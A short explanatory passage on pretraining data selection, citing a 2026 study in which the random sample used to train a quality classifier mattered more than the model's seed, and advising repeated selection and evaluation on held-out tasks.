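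Results from a single selection can also be misleading. In a French-language experiment, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that changing the random sample used to train the quality classifier affected results more than changing the language model's random seed. Developers should therefore repeat the selection as well as the training, and test the models on tasks they did not use to choose the target.
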